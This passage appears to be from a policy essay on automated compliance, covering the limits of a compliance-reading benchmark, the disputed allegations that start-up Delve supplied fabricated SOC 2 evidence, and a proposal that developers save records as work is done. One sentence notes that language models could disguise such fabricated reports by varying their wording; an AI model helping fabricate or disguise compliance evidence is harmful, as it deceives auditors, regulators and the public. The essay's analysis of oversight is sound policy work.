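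A trigger like the one O'Keefe and Frazier propose would also need a test of whether AI can do the work. The ratings in AIReg-Bench measure only how well a model reads an account of compliance. If lawmakers used such a score as the trigger, the duty could begin once models were good at producing convincing accounts, possibly well before they could establish whether those accounts were true.

A serious dispute has already arisen over automated compliance reports allegedly based on fabricated evidence. Delve, an American start-up valued at about $300 million, sells software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports, in which an auditor assesses a company's security controls. In March 2026 an anonymous critic called DeepDelver published *Delve*, which accused the company of selling fake compliance. According to Blasting News' *Scandalo Delve* (2026), the critic alleged that Delve gave customers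 invented board minutes and results of tests that never took place, and that it wrote the auditors' conclusions before any auditor had examined the evidence. The critic also claimed that 99.8% of the leaked SOC 2 drafts had identical text, including the same grammatical mistakes.

Delve denies this and says it is an automation platform that collects information for independent, licensed auditors, who alone issue the reports and opinions. The company said in a statement quoted in AIChief's *delve under fire for fake compliance customer deception* that "draft templates are not the same as 'pre-filled evidence'". Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, treats the allegations as disputed and unresolved.

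Delve's distinction is fair in principle. Any two reports from the same template will share a lot of text, so identical wording proves little. A template for board minutes, with blanks for the date, the people present and their decisions, becomes false evidence when somebody fills it in for a meeting that never happened, or when the software supplies a standard answer and the customer clicks "accept". The more serious allegation is that the conclusions existed before the audit. If so, the auditor's signature shows only that somebody signed. Timestamps on the drafts, the evidence and the auditor's notes could help settle this, provided they come from systems Delve doesn't control.

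The critic also alleged that Delve used little AI. If so, the case is mainly about customers who want a certificate quickly and a seller with every reason to provide it. Language models would make the same scheme harder to detect, because they could word every report differently and avoid repeating grammatical mistakes.

Lawmakers who want to use automation to justify stricter duties should therefore start by requiring developers to save records as the work is done. A developer can save 500 transcripts, their grades, and the fingerprints of the model and filter for almost nothing, while inventing a consistent set afterwards would take real effort. Such a requirement, which California's SB 53 lacks, would cost developers little even without AI. Reviewers could then write their own summary of the records or have a model of their choosing write it.
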